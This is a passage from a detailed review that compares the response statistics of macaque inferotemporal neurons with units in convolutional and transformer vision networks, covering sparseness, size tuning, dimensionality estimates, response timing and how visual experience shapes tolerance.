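R_max and R_min are the neuron's highest and lowest firing rates for that shape across the four sizes, and the result is averaged over the eight shapes. Relative tolerance is the correlation between the neuron's responses to the eight shapes at one size and its responses to them at another, averaged over all six pairs of sizes. It is 1 if the pattern of preferences never changes and negative if preferences tend to reverse.

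For the star and the disc, units A and B have similar absolute tolerances (0.67 and 0.58) but very different relative tolerances (1 and −0.33). Bandwidth is closer to the absolute measure because both describe how much the response to a given object changes with size.

In Zhivago and Arun's recordings, selectivity correlated negatively with absolute size tolerance (−0.81) and positively with relative size tolerance (0.55). They argue that earlier reports of a trade-off between selectivity and tolerance, including DiCarlo and Rust's, were about absolute tolerance.

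The first correlation is partly a product of the formulas. Background firing raises absolute tolerance by adding the same amount to R_max and R_min, and it also lowers the selectivity index. When Zhivago and Arun subtracted the background rate, the correlation weakened to −0.46.

The second correlation has a different problem, because random variation alone can change the apparent preferences of a broadly tuned neuron, which responds almost equally to all eight shapes. Correcting for how consistently each neuron responded across repeated trials lowered the correlation from 0.55 to 0.31. It remained statistically significant but accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between neurons, which is too little to predict a neuron's relative tolerance from its selectivity. Visual experience can also reshape a neuron's size tolerance, as Li and DiCarlo found in *Unsupervised Natural Visual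 Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*.

### Retinal, physical and relative size

"Size" can mean three things. Retinal size is the visual angle, which roughly doubles when the object's distance halves. Physical size is the object's size in centimetres, and relative size is the size of one thing compared with another, such as an eye compared with a face. Enlarging a picture on a screen at a fixed distance increases retinal and physical size together. The measured bandwidth in octaves is therefore about the same for both, so it cannot show which of them the neuron responds to.

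Khandhadia, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding of 3D physical dimensions by face-selective cortical neurons*, separated physical size from retinal size. They recorded from a face patch, a small region of IT where most neurons respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Two macaques viewed a realistic three-dimensional model of a macaque's head on a stereoscopic display, at nine sizes and nine apparent distances. A head of 8.7 centimetres at about 64 centimetres spans the same 7.8 degrees of visual angle as one of 17.3 centimetres at about 127, so a neuron that responded only to retinal size would not distinguish between them. Physical size had the stronger influence on 65 of the 87 neurons, and retinal size on the other 22.

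With retinal size held constant, 58 of these 87 neurons responded most strongly to either the largest or the smallest head, and only five to the average real head size of 13 centimetres. If preferences had been spread evenly over the nine sizes, about 19 neurons would have preferred one of the two extremes.

The team then tested another 69 neurons with heads from 1.3 to 26 centimetres, and 51 of them responded most strongly to very small heads, very large heads or both. This experiment kept the distance at 90 centimetres, so it does not separate physical from retinal size, but it shows that the preference for extremes extended beyond the original range. Khandhadia and colleagues consider the result consistent with predictive coding, the idea that neurons signal departures from what the brain expects.

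The bandwidth formula does not work for such neurons. If the response is strongest at the largest size tested, there is no upper half-peak size to measure, and if it is strong at both extremes and weak in between, there is no single peak. The time window also matters, because the preference for extremes emerged about 150 milliseconds after the face appeared and was not fully developed until about 250 milliseconds. A spike count that ends at 210 milliseconds, like the one Lehky and colleagues used, would miss much of it. It is unclear how far these findings apply to the rest of IT, because the recordings come from one face patch and nearly all the neurons were face-selective.

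A network that receives a single flat photograph has no stereoscopic depth, and if the object is on a plain grey background, there is also no scenery from which to infer its distance. The network's units are then tuned to the size of the object's image. IT neurons with the same bandwidths might instead be tuned to the object's physical size.

Tolerance to size is also ambiguous because enlarging a whole object leaves its proportions unchanged. A tolerant neuron might be detecting one feature regardless of the others or responding to the proportions between features. Vighneshvel and Arun (2015), in *Coding of relative size in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, tested 103 IT neurons with two-part shapes, doubling the size of either part, both or neither. They reasoned that a neuron sensitive to the parts' absolute size would typically change its response most when both parts doubled, whereas one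 sensitive to proportions would respond about equally to the original and the doubled shape.

Most neurons were sensitive to the absolute size of the parts, but a subpopulation was sensitive to their relative size. Neurons also kept their shape preferences better when the proportions stayed the same. Among 42 neurons with consistent preferences, responses to the shapes had an average correlation of 0.60 between the two versions with the same proportions, and 0.42 between the two versions with only one part enlarged. Image similarity cannot explain this result, because the two versions with the same proportions differed most in their pixels.

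The same ambiguity affects the labels researchers give to network units. If a "face" unit still prefers faces when the whole photograph is enlarged, it could be responding to the arrangement of the features or just to an eye. Enlarging the eyes while leaving the rest of the face unchanged would help distinguish these possibilities.

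## What happened when network units were given the same tests?

Two studies from 2016 measured artificial networks the way Lehky and colleagues had measured IT, and one of them also covered size tuning and several other properties. The networks were AlexNet, from 2012, and two versions of VGG, a deeper convolutional design from 2014. All three had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. These networks are now old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

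### Sparseness in AlexNet and VGG-16

Tripp compared IT with the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. In some respects, the last and third-to-last layers resembled IT more closely than the second-to-last layer, which earlier comparisons had focused on.

The 806 photographs came from the supplementary file of the IT study, which contained them at 60 by 60 pixels instead of the original 125 by 125. Tripp trimmed their borders, evened out their grey backgrounds and placed each one on a larger grey field. The objects were still easy to identify. In each layer, Tripp kept the 674 units with the highest peak responses to the images, to match the number of neurons in the IT recordings. The number had to match because kurtosis grows with sample size, but the units did not have to be the ones with the highest peaks.

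Population sparseness in the network was similar to that in IT, as was the shape of its distribution across images. But single-unit selectivity exceeded population sparseness in all six layers, the reverse of the pattern in IT. The distributions of selectivity also had longer tails than in IT.

Tripp attributes much of the networks' sparseness to some units that were active very rarely, while the rest were less sparse than average. A few such units could reverse the order of mean selectivity and mean population sparseness. A unit that responds to only one of 806 images has an excess kurtosis of about 801. If ten of the 674 units do this and all the others have a kurtosis of zero, mean selectivity is 11.9. But the ten responses involve at most ten of the 806 images, so they hardly affect population sparseness for the other images. The IT recordings showed no sign of such extreme selectivity.

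The match in population sparseness may also depend on how Tripp chose the units. If every unit were either silent or active at one fixed level, the excess kurtosis across units would be 15.1 when 5% of them responded to an image and 5.1 when 10% did. The IT median of 9.61 lies between these values. Selecting units by their peak response could plausibly double or halve the share that is active, and Tripp reports no sparseness values for randomly selected units. The IT sample involved no similar preference for strong responses.

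### Size tuning and separability

For the size test, Tripp scaled pictures of a banana, a shoe and a car, and measured the bandwidths of the 200 units that responded most strongly to each object. The most common bandwidth in AlexNet was about 1 octave, compared with about 1.5 in IT. The largest in AlexNet was 4.6 octaves, while a few IT cells reached 4 octaves or more, the top of the measured range. The histogram for VGG-16 was similar.

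Tripp describes both histograms as quite similar to the one from IT. The overall shapes do agree, but the half-octave difference is not negligible, since it separates a twofold range of sizes from a nearly threefold one. The procedures also differed, because the IT experiments tested each cell with its own critical feature, while Tripp used the same three objects throughout and selected units separately for each object.

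Another test examined whether units treat shape and size separably, meaning that a unit's response is the product of one factor for shape and another for size. Such a unit responds most strongly to the same shape at every size and to the same size for every shape. Tripp used the six shapes from the 1983 IT experiments at three sizes, and used a neuron from that study with both properties as a reference.

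Many units in AlexNet's second-to-last layer kept similar preferences among the shapes as size changed, with an average correlation between sizes above 0.75. But only a small minority had one preferred size for all six shapes, and the other layers of both networks gave similar results. The networks therefore matched IT in bandwidth but not in separability. A histogram of bandwidths would not show this difference, because a unit can have a bandwidth of 1 octave for both the banana and the shoe even if it prefers a small banana and a large shoe.

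The mismatch in size preference is probably smaller than it looks, because the reference was a single neuron that the 1983 study published as an example, and published examples tend to be unusually clear. A fair comparison would need the fraction of IT neurons that keep one preferred size across shapes, measured with the same stimuli. The networks matched IT more closely on position. In the last two layers of both networks, preferences among shapes were about as stable across positions as in IT, and a substantial fraction of units preferred the same position for at least five of the six shapes.

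### Rotation, occlusion and clutter

Rotating an object revealed larger differences between network units and IT neurons. In earlier recordings, most IT neurons responded best to one view of a bent-wire object, and their responses fell off smoothly as the object rotated away from that view. Most network units had several peaks. Some units in AlexNet's third-to-last layer had fairly narrow peaks like those in IT, but two instead of one, perhaps because its training photographs included mirror-image copies. The units' responses to a human head were more like those in IT. Some units responded best to the front view and others to both profiles. Face-selective neurons show the same two patterns, though with somewhat narrower tuning.

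When black squares hid part of a shape, units tended to keep their order of preference among shapes, as IT neurons do, but their responses dropped much more steeply. With half the image covered, VGG-16 units responded weakly and about equally to every shape. The test conditions explain part of the difference from IT. In the IT experiment, the shape appeared after the squares, which made the two easier to tell apart, and in some trials the squares moved. Tripp imitated the delay by colouring the shapes red and the motion by blurring the squares. Both changes made the drop less steep, and with blurred squares AlexNet's responses were similar to those of IT. The match is only partial, because the IT neurons responded about equally to half-covered shapes whether the squares moved or not.

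Network units differed systematically from IT neurons in their responses to clutter. If an IT neuron fires 10 spikes per second to a cup and 20 to a hat, it typically fires about 15, the average, to the two together. Tripp tested the units with 16 pairs formed from eight of the 806 images, with one object above the centre and one below. The units' responses varied widely and typically lay between the average and the sum, or between 15 and 30 in this example.

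Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) applied this test to VGG-16 and several other networks in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*. They plotted each unit's response to a group of objects against the sum of its responses to the objects alone. Perfect averaging gives a slope of 0.50 for two objects and 0.33 for three. In a late layer of VGG-16, the slopes were 0.60 and 0.42, fairly close to perfect averaging.

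An untrained VGG-16 had a slope of 0.50 for pairs, the value expected from averaging. Its units responded almost identically to every image, so their response to two objects was about the same as their response to either one, and thus as the average. Jacob and colleagues call this a trivial outcome. A slope near 0.50 is therefore informative only if the units also respond differently to different images.

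Tripp's last test, which came closer to the question of content, used twelve of the pictures that Tanaka's group had simplified in their search for critical features. One was a striped cat, reduced to one striped ball on top of another. Tripp found the AlexNet units that responded most strongly to each original. For many pairs, a substantial fraction of these units responded at least as strongly to the simplified version. The clearest exception was a person in a lab coat, whose simplified version, a black circle over a white one, was a poor substitute. Simplified versions of other objects matched or exceeded the original less often.

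This result is striking because Tanaka's group had chosen the simplifications to suit particular neurons, without considering networks. But it is limited, because Tripp tested the network on twelve ready-made pairs and did not search for each unit's own critical feature. Units that tolerate the same simplification as a neuron may still differ from it in their responses to other images.

### A different verdict on VGG-19

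Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, applied the IT statistics to VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They analysed the last seven layers: four convolutional layers with 100,352 units each, two fully connected layers with 4,096 each, and the final layer with 1,000. They used all the units instead of selecting some by their peaks. They showed the network the 806 photographs from the IT study and then the 50,000 pictures of the ImageNet validation set, which is used to test trained networks.

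They concluded that the network units' statistics are "fundamentally different" from those of IT, apart from some special cases. The table shows whether single-neuron selectivity or population sparseness was higher on each measure. The entries for VGG-19 hold in most but not all cases.

| Measure | IT | AlexNet and VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis, raw responses | Population | Single units | Single units |
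| Kurtosis, normalised | Population | Not reported | Population |
| Tail index, raw responses | Population | Not reported | Single units |
| Tail index, normalised | Population | Not reported | Single units |

Kurtosis is the only measure the two studies share. For raw responses, both found that it is higher for single units than for the population, the reverse of IT. Dong and Hu included every unit, so the reversal cannot be just a result of Tripp's selection of units by their peaks.

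Their conclusions differ largely because they asked different questions. Tripp compared population sparseness in the networks with population sparseness in IT and found similar levels. Dong and Hu focused on whether population sparseness or single-unit selectivity was larger, and added the tail index. They conclude that VGG-19's population responses are less sparse than IT's, but they base this mainly on sparseness being lower than selectivity in VGG-19. A network's population sparseness can be lower than its units' selectivity and still match IT's.

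The levels are hard to compare across the two studies. The upper limit on a row's excess kurtosis is about 669 for Tripp's 674 units but more than 100,000 for a whole convolutional layer of VGG-19. The inputs also differed. Tripp placed small copies of the pictures on a larger grey field, whereas Dong and Hu enlarged each picture to fill the network's whole input.

### Normalisation and the tail index

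Normalised kurtosis is the only measure that gives the same order in VGG-19 as in IT. Dong and Hu suspect that noise caused this exception, since kurtosis is sensitive to noise. Noise is an unlikely cause, because a trained network gives the same response to the same image every time.

They mention a better explanation elsewhere in the paper, which is that dividing by a very small mean produces a very large number. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to one of the 806 images and with 0 to the rest. Its mean response is about 0.012, so its normalised response to that image is 806. A unit that responds with 5 to every image has a normalised response of 1. Before normalisation, the response of 10 was not unusual. Afterwards, the row for that image contains a single value of 806 among mostly far smaller values, and the kurtosis of the row approaches its maximum.

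Normalisation is meant to stop generally active neurons from making a population look sparse, but in a network with many nearly silent units it exaggerates rare responses. It greatly raised both the mean and the median population kurtosis of VGG-19, while in IT it lowered the median somewhat. The shared order in the table therefore seems to have different causes in the two systems and is weak evidence that they are similar.

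Dong and Hu trust the tail index more because it uses only large responses. But it also has a problem with silent units. If a unit is active for only 20 of the 806 images, about 61 of the 81 "largest" responses the index uses are zeros.

Dong and colleagues had a similar difficulty in their later simulations. When they added noise that turned many responses into zeros and the rest into whole numbers, they found the tail index too sensitive to describe the data and switched to another kind of noise. Network units that output zero whenever their total input is negative also produce many exact zeros. The tail indices of VGG-19 therefore call for some caution, although they point in the same direction as raw kurtosis.

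### What changed from layer to layer

In VGG-19, selectivity and population sparseness both tended to rise through the four convolutional layers and were usually lower in the fully connected layers. Dong and Hu conclude that the last convolutional layer represents objects through many complex features and that the later layers reduce these to a smaller set of category prototypes.

This argument infers the content of features from the shape of a distribution, and it has the same weakness as the earlier argument about IT. In convolutional layers, a unit's selectivity also depends on where its pattern appears. The 100,352 units are 512 filters, each repeated at 196 positions, so a unit may stay silent for most images because its pattern is rare or because the pattern usually appears elsewhere in the picture. Units in such a layer can therefore be highly selective even if their features are fairly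 simple. A unit in a fully connected layer can respond to a pattern at many positions, which would lower its selectivity without making the pattern any simpler.

Dong and Hu also examined how the statistics change with sample size. In the convolutional layers, the kurtosis of single units levelled off only above about 10,000 images. In the first two fully connected layers, it was still rising quickly. They suggest that 806 images may also be too few to characterise IT neurons. This is possible, but the rise in the network probably depends on units that are rarely active, and a small sample tends to miss their few responses. The responses of the recorded IT neurons appeared to have a ceiling, so their kurtosis might level off with fewer images.

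The journal version, *Statistics of Visual Responses to Image Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons* (2017), repeats the phrase "fundamentally different". But according to its abstract, the statistics of the layers "do not substantially change" with more units and images, while the 2016 version warned that the conclusions could change substantially. The two statements are compatible if the later one refers to the pattern across layers. In the 2016 data, kurtosis rose with sample size, but the trend from layer to layer stayed much the same.

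### Dimensionality and the size of the sample

Dong and Hu's third statistic was intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent patterns of variation in a response matrix. If 4,096 units all rise and fall together, their responses have one dimension, and if they form two groups that vary independently, their responses have two. The Lehky team's 2014 follow-up, *Dimensionality of Object Representations in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, had estimated about 100 dimensions for IT.

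The method starts with principal component analysis, which splits the matrix into uncorrelated patterns and ranks them by how much variance each explains. The researchers then shuffle the responses and repeat the analysis. A pattern counts as a real dimension if it explains more variance than the pattern of the same rank in the shuffled data. Because the count depends on the amount of data, they repeat it for many subsets of images and neurons, fit a curve to the results, and extrapolate to an unlimited number of both. Extrapolating over neurons first gives a different answer from extrapolating over images first.

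The table gives Dong and Hu's estimates. The first number in each cell comes from extrapolating over neurons or units first, and the second from extrapolating over images first.

| | 806 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| IT | 87 / 105 | Not available |
| VGG-19, last convolutional layer | 234 / 284 | 1,504 / 1,569 |
| VGG-19, first fully connected layer | 75 / 102 | 357 / 336 |
| VGG-19, second fully connected layer | 55 / 74 | 125 / 117 |

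The estimated dimensionality of the first fully connected layer depends heavily on the number of images. With 806 images, the estimate is 75 to 102, close to IT's 87 to 105. With 50,000 images, it is 336 to 357. The network is the same and both estimates are supposed to describe an unlimited number of images, so the extrapolation from 806 images was too low by a factor of three to five. A researcher with only the smaller set might have concluded that this layer represents objects with about as many independent features as IT does. The estimate for the second fully connected layer was below the IT range with 806 images, but is the closest to that range with 50,000.

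The table shows that the match holds for one set of images and that the extrapolated estimates still depend on that set. It does not establish that IT has several hundred dimensions, because no one has shown these neurons 50,000 images, and the IT estimate could grow by more or less than the network's.

The increase may also come partly from the variety of the images, since more varied images can produce more varied responses even if their number stays the same. The small set consists of single objects on grey backgrounds, while the large one contains full photographs from the 1,000 categories that VGG-19 was trained to classify. Dong and Hu attribute the increase mainly to the size of the set, but the two sets in the table differ in both size and variety. Repeating the extrapolation with 806 pictures drawn from the larger set would separate the two explanations.

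Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, analyse the effect of sample size for a related measure, the participation ratio. If λ stands for the variance that each pattern explains, then:

participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / sum of λ²

For ten patterns of equal variance the ratio is 10, and adding a very weak eleventh hardly changes it. When researchers calculate the ratio from P images and Q neurons, the result is too low. Under certain simplifying assumptions, the relation is approximately:

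1 / measured ratio = 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true ratio

With 806 images and 674 neurons, a true ratio of 100 would appear as about 79 and a true ratio of 1,000 as about 269, so a tenfold difference between two systems would shrink to a little more than threefold. The measured ratio could not exceed 367, however large the true one was. These figures do not apply directly to the estimates in the table, which use a different count and an extrapolation, but they show how small samples can make two systems look more alike than they are.

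Chun and colleagues derive a corrected estimator that removes most of this bias. When they drew random subsets from recordings of macaque IT, the corrected estimate stayed nearly the same at every sample size, while the usual estimate kept changing. Researchers can read out every unit in a network, so there they only need to correct for the number of images. A comparison of IT and VGG-19 with this method would be more trustworthy than the 2016 one, provided that both systems were shown the same kind of images. The basic correction doesn't fix an unrepresentative sample of images.

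### A shared order of invariances

Ratan Murty and Arun (2017) compared an ordering instead of a distribution in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*. They asked whether IT neurons tolerate some changes to an object better than others, and whether a network's tolerances follow the same order.

The comparison is fair only if the changes are equally large. The team rotated ten objects in depth by 30 and 75 degrees and measured the total pixel change. They then shrank, shifted or rotated each object in the image plane until the total pixel change was the same. On average, the larger rotation in depth was equivalent to shrinking the object to 0.71 of its size, moving it by 2.7 degrees of visual angle or rotating it in the image plane by about 40 degrees.

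Relative tolerance was measured for each of 127 IT neurons in two macaques by correlating its responses to the ten original images with its responses to the ten altered ones. With the smaller changes, tolerance was about equally strong for size, position, rotation in the plane and rotation in depth. With the larger ones, tolerance to size and position was stronger than tolerance to either kind of rotation. About 42% of neurons kept a statistically significant correlation for changes of size and position, compared with 28% for the two kinds of rotation.

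The same order appeared in VGG-16. Ratan Murty and Arun focused on a late convolutional layer, chosen because its pattern of similarities among the original objects matched IT best. Later layers gave qualitatively similar results. The raw pixels, a standard model of V1 and the network's second layer did not show the IT pattern. The team concludes that rotation is computationally harder to handle than changes in size and position.

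The comparison with simpler representations makes this better evidence than a match in average sparseness, which does not distinguish IT from V4. But the result is coarse, because there are only six ways to choose the two strongest of four invariances, so two unrelated systems would agree one time in six. Convolution and pooling also build some tolerance to position into the network, regardless of what it learns.

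The result does not contradict Tripp's finding that few units keep one preferred size. Ratan Murty and Arun tested whether a unit keeps its preferences among objects, and many of Tripp's units did so too. They also changed object size by at most half an octave, which is well within the bandwidth of a typical neuron or unit. Average correlations were higher in the network layer than in IT. Ratan Murty and Arun suggest this may be because they sampled about 100 neurons but all 100,000 units. Trial-to-trial variation in the neurons' firing probably contributed too, since it lowers correlations and the network has none.

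### Later networks

The 2021 study by Jacob and colleagues comes closest to a broader repeat, covering AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and two depths of ResNet. All five networks showed "correlated sparseness", a pattern known from IT in which units that respond to few shapes are also sharply tuned to gradual changes in those shapes. All five were also sensitive to the relative size of an object's parts, though in VGG-16 the effect was far smaller than in IT. An untrained VGG-16 showed both effects, and its correlated sparseness was stronger than in the trained version. The network's design can therefore produce that similarity to IT without any learning.

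These are still convolutional networks trained to classify photographs. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the IT sparseness or size-tuning tests on vision transformers, self-supervised networks (which learn from images without labels) or adversarially trained networks (which learn from images altered to mislead them). It is unknown whether the 2016 results extend to such networks.

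Some recent work comes close to giving network units the same tests. Robinson (2025) compared how specialised individual units are in convolutional networks and transformers, including self-supervised ones, and found specialisation in some models but not others. In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty examined 35 networks and identified units that respond preferentially to categories such as faces or scenes. They found systematic differences from the human visual cortex, but they compared the units with brain imaging, which pools the activity of very many neurons, rather than with recordings from single IT cells.

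Repeating the tests on a transformer would first require deciding what counts as a unit. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) treats every number in every list as a separate unit, which gives up to 151,296 candidates in the model it describes. It keeps 2,000 of them based on their maximum activation. Tripp selected units in much the same way.

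*IRIS* (2026), which tests transformers for the orientation tuning typical of V1, averages over the patches instead. It also compares three definitions of a unit: the raw numbers, the units inside the transformer's processing blocks, and the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to represent a layer's activity as a few features from a large learned set.

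The choice would directly affect sparseness. If a feature has a value of 10 in one of 196 patches and 0 in the others, counting every patch separately adds one strong response and 195 zeros to the row for that image. Averaging over patches adds a single weak response of about 0.05. The same transformer could therefore be sparser than IT under one definition and less sparse under the other.

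## How reliable is inferotemporal cortex as a reference?

The comparisons so far treated the IT figures as fixed, but those figures depend on the neurons measured, the stretch of time covered, and the animals' histories. Changing any of these can shift a statistic, sometimes by more than the gap between a network and IT.

### The neurons that electrodes miss

Experimenters traditionally advanced a single electrode slowly through the cortex and listened for spikes, so they missed neurons that did not fire while the tip was nearby. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* points out that hundreds of neurons lie within about 50 micrometres of the tip, close enough to detect, yet experimenters still had to search for active ones. It also mentions a suggestion that over 90% of cortical neurons are silent. The review *How silent is the brain* calls neurons that fire rarely,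 or only to very specific stimuli, "dark neurons", by analogy with dark matter.

Missing them makes a population look less sparse than it is. Adding silent neurons to a row of the response matrix changes neither the sum of the responses nor the sum of their squares, only the number of neurons. If an electrode can find only a share f of all neurons and the rest are silent, then for the activity fraction a:

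true a = f × measured a

Lehky and colleagues reported a raw population index S of 0.56, which corresponds to an a of about 0.44. If they missed one silent neuron for every neuron they recorded, the true a would be 0.22 and S would be 0.78. If they missed nine for every one, S would be 0.96. The normalised index could not include silent neurons, because it would divide zero by zero.

Measured average single-neuron selectivity is probably too low for a similar reason. An electrode is unlikely to find an extremely selective neuron, such as one that fires to one photograph in 806. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* found that neurons in V1 and V4 with higher baseline firing rates tended to be less sparse, so a search that favours fast-firing neurons also favours unselective ones.

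Choosing neurons because they respond well to the experimenter's images raises average selectivity by removing neurons that respond about equally to everything. Franco and colleagues applied such a filter, and these filters can remove many neurons. DiCarlo and Maunsell (2003), in *Anterior Inferotemporal Neurons of Monkeys Engaged in Object Recognition*, recorded even marginally responsive neurons, then excluded 74 of 220 because they did not respond significantly to the test shapes at any of three positions.

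Tripp found extreme selectivity in some network units but not in IT, and this mismatch may not be real, because the IT neurons were found by searching for active ones. An electrode search would probably have missed a neuron that responds strongly to only a single photograph, but Tripp kept the network units with the highest peaks, which would include a unit like that. A fairer test would also drop network units with very low average activity, to imitate the search.

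Two-photon calcium imaging avoids the search because a microscope records all the labelled neurons in its field of view, which produce a protein that glows when they are active. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used this method to record 1,225 V1 neurons in one awake macaque and 982 in another while the animals viewed 2,250 natural images. On average, only 0.49% of the neurons in the first animal and 0.42% in the second responded to an image at more than half their own peak. The average neuron responded this strongly to about the same share of the images. Tang and colleagues describe these responses as ten times sparser than earlier electrode recordings had implied.

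DiCarlo and Rust's corresponding figure for single neurons in V4 and IT, recorded with electrodes, was about 10% of images. The contrast is suggestive, but it cannot be used to correct the IT figure. V1 neurons respond to only a tiny part of each image, and a neuron's peak response over 2,250 images tends to be higher than its peak over a few hundred, so fewer images exceed half of it. Results also differ between methods within V1, where the dual-feature study used silicon probes and found a substantial proportion of non-sparse neurons. However, sampling does not distort every measure. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* reports that permanently implanted arrays, which involve no such search, agree with single electrodes on the proportion of V1 neurons tuned to orientation.

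Tang and colleagues also tested how much the rare strong responses matter. A decoder that used all the responses identified which of the 2,250 images the first monkey had seen with 54% accuracy, compared with 0.04% by chance. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, accuracy was 28%. But reaching 99% of the full accuracy required the strongest 40%, so much of the information was in weaker responses. These have little influence on measures such as kurtosis.

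### A response that changes within a fifth of a second

An IT neuron's response to a photograph develops over a few hundred milliseconds, and its tuning can change during that time, whereas AlexNet gives one set of responses per photograph. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from two face patches in three macaques using Neuropixels probes, which record from hundreds of contacts at once. In the main experiment, the animals viewed 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each.

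The team described each image with 60 numbers derived from AlexNet's third-to-last layer. For each neuron, they used linear regression to find its preferred axis, the direction in this 60-dimensional space along which its response increases most. They fitted one axis to the neuron's responses to faces and another to its responses to other objects, and repeated this in 20-millisecond windows.

Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the face and object axes were aligned. Both pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, which is useful for telling faces from other things. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis changed abruptly across the population, while the object axis did not change. In 62% of the neurons in the first patch, the face axis clearly reversed along the two main dimensions. The neurons also became tuned to details that distinguish one face from another,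 such as the distance between the eyes. A decoder trained to reconstruct faces from the early responses failed completely on the late ones.

Two of the statistics used to compare IT with networks changed at the same time. Population sparseness rose, as did the number of dimensions needed to explain 90% of the variation in responses to faces, from 79 to 91. When Shi and colleagues applied the analysis to AlexNet's face-selective units, the units' face and object axes were correlated, as expected of units with fixed tuning.

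The switch itself is more certain than its meaning. Shi and colleagues interpret it as a change from detecting a face to identifying it. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist who was not involved, says it could also be a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience. In Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, senior author Doris Tsao draws the much broader conclusion that the idea of cells with static tuning functions "is simply not true". The data support this for faces, but the same neurons kept a stable axis for other objects. Outside the face patches, many neurons also changed their axis for the stimuli they preferred, though usually more weakly and less consistently.

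This complicates using a "face neuron" to test an interpretability claim about content. A unit whose responses match the neuron's could be labelled "detects faces" or "distinguishes between faces", depending on when the experimenter counted the neuron's spikes. Lehky and colleagues counted from 71 to 210 milliseconds, which would combine both phases of a face patch's response.

Combining phases can also change a sparseness value drastically. Suppose ten neurons respond to a face. In the early window all of them fire 50 spikes per second, and in a late window of equal length one still fires 50 while the other nine have dropped to 5:

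| Window | One neuron | Each of the other nine | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Late | 50 | 5 | 0.74 |
| Both together | 50 | 27.5 | 0.05 |

The value for the combined window is far from the midpoint of the other two because the strong early responses hide the late differences. A network layer with an S of 0.74 would match these neurons or differ greatly from them, depending on the window.

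Very short windows create a different problem. With ten presentations, a single spike in a 20-millisecond window amounts to 5 spikes per second, compared with 0.7 in the window Lehky and colleagues used. Weak responses therefore often register as zero, which makes a population look sparser. This effect could explain some of the increase in sparseness that Shi and colleagues observed, since firing was already declining after its peak at 93 milliseconds.

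Preferences for coarse and fine detail also shift over time. Toosi, Karami and colleagues, in *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex*, recorded 266 responsive IT neurons in two macaques. They filtered images into five bands of spatial frequency, from coarse to fine, and scrambled them so that no object remained. Between 70 and 170 milliseconds, 40% of neurons with a significant preference for one band preferred the coarsest and 16% the finest. Over the next 100 milliseconds, 38% preferred the coarsest and 47% the finest.

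The change in average firing was much smaller. The neurons fired about 9% more strongly to the coarsest band than to the finest in the early period, and about 5% more strongly to the finest in the late period. An assessment in the journal eLife describes the shift as interesting and consistent with research on early visual areas, but the methods as incomplete.

If the shift is real, it could affect size tuning, because doubling the size of a picture halves all its spatial frequencies. A neuron that favours coarse detail early and fine detail late might respond best to a large picture at first and to a small one later. A spike count over the whole period would then show a wide size bandwidth, even if the neuron was narrowly tuned at every moment. Toosi and colleagues did not vary object size, so this is only a prediction.

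### What the animal has seen

IT responses also depend on experience, and a few hours of it can change them. *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation* (Li and DiCarlo) tested whether the brain learns size tolerance because images seen in quick succession usually show the same object. If it does, showing different objects in quick succession should damage that tolerance.

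They recorded from sites in anterior IT of two macaques. For each site they chose a preferred object and a less preferred one from a set of 96, and measured the responses to both at 1.5, 4.5 and 9 degrees. The monkey then looked freely at a screen on which one of the two objects appeared from time to time. About 100 milliseconds after the monkey's gaze landed on the object, the object changed size. When the change involved one chosen size, such as 9 degrees, the object also turned into the other object. When it involved the opposite extreme, 1.5 degrees, the object kept its identity, which served as a control.

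After 800 to 1,600 such swaps over two to three hours, the sites distinguished the two objects less well at the swapped size. The difference between their responses to the two objects shrank by about 5 spikes per second for every 400 swaps, from an initial average of about 20. It did not change significantly at the control size. A second experiment, in which the objects grew, shrank and changed identity smoothly, gave similar results. Across both experiments, 17 of 42 sites showed a significant loss at the swapped size within a single session, compared with 3 at the control size, about as many as chance would produce.

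Some sites with only a weak preference at the swapped size came to prefer the other object. The average firing rate did not change, so the experience altered the order of preference, which recognition at different sizes depends on. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021) later built a model of this kind of plasticity to predict how such experience affects human recognition (*Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*).

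Objects are not swapped in this way in ordinary life, so the experiment does not imply that size tolerance in IT is unstable from day to day. But measured tolerance does depend partly on what the animal has seen, including during laboratory training. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) compared three macaques trained to tell eight objects apart with three that had never learned the task. While both groups passively viewed pictures of the objects, the median selectivity of recording sites for these objects was 63% higher in the trained animals (0.048 compared with 0.029).

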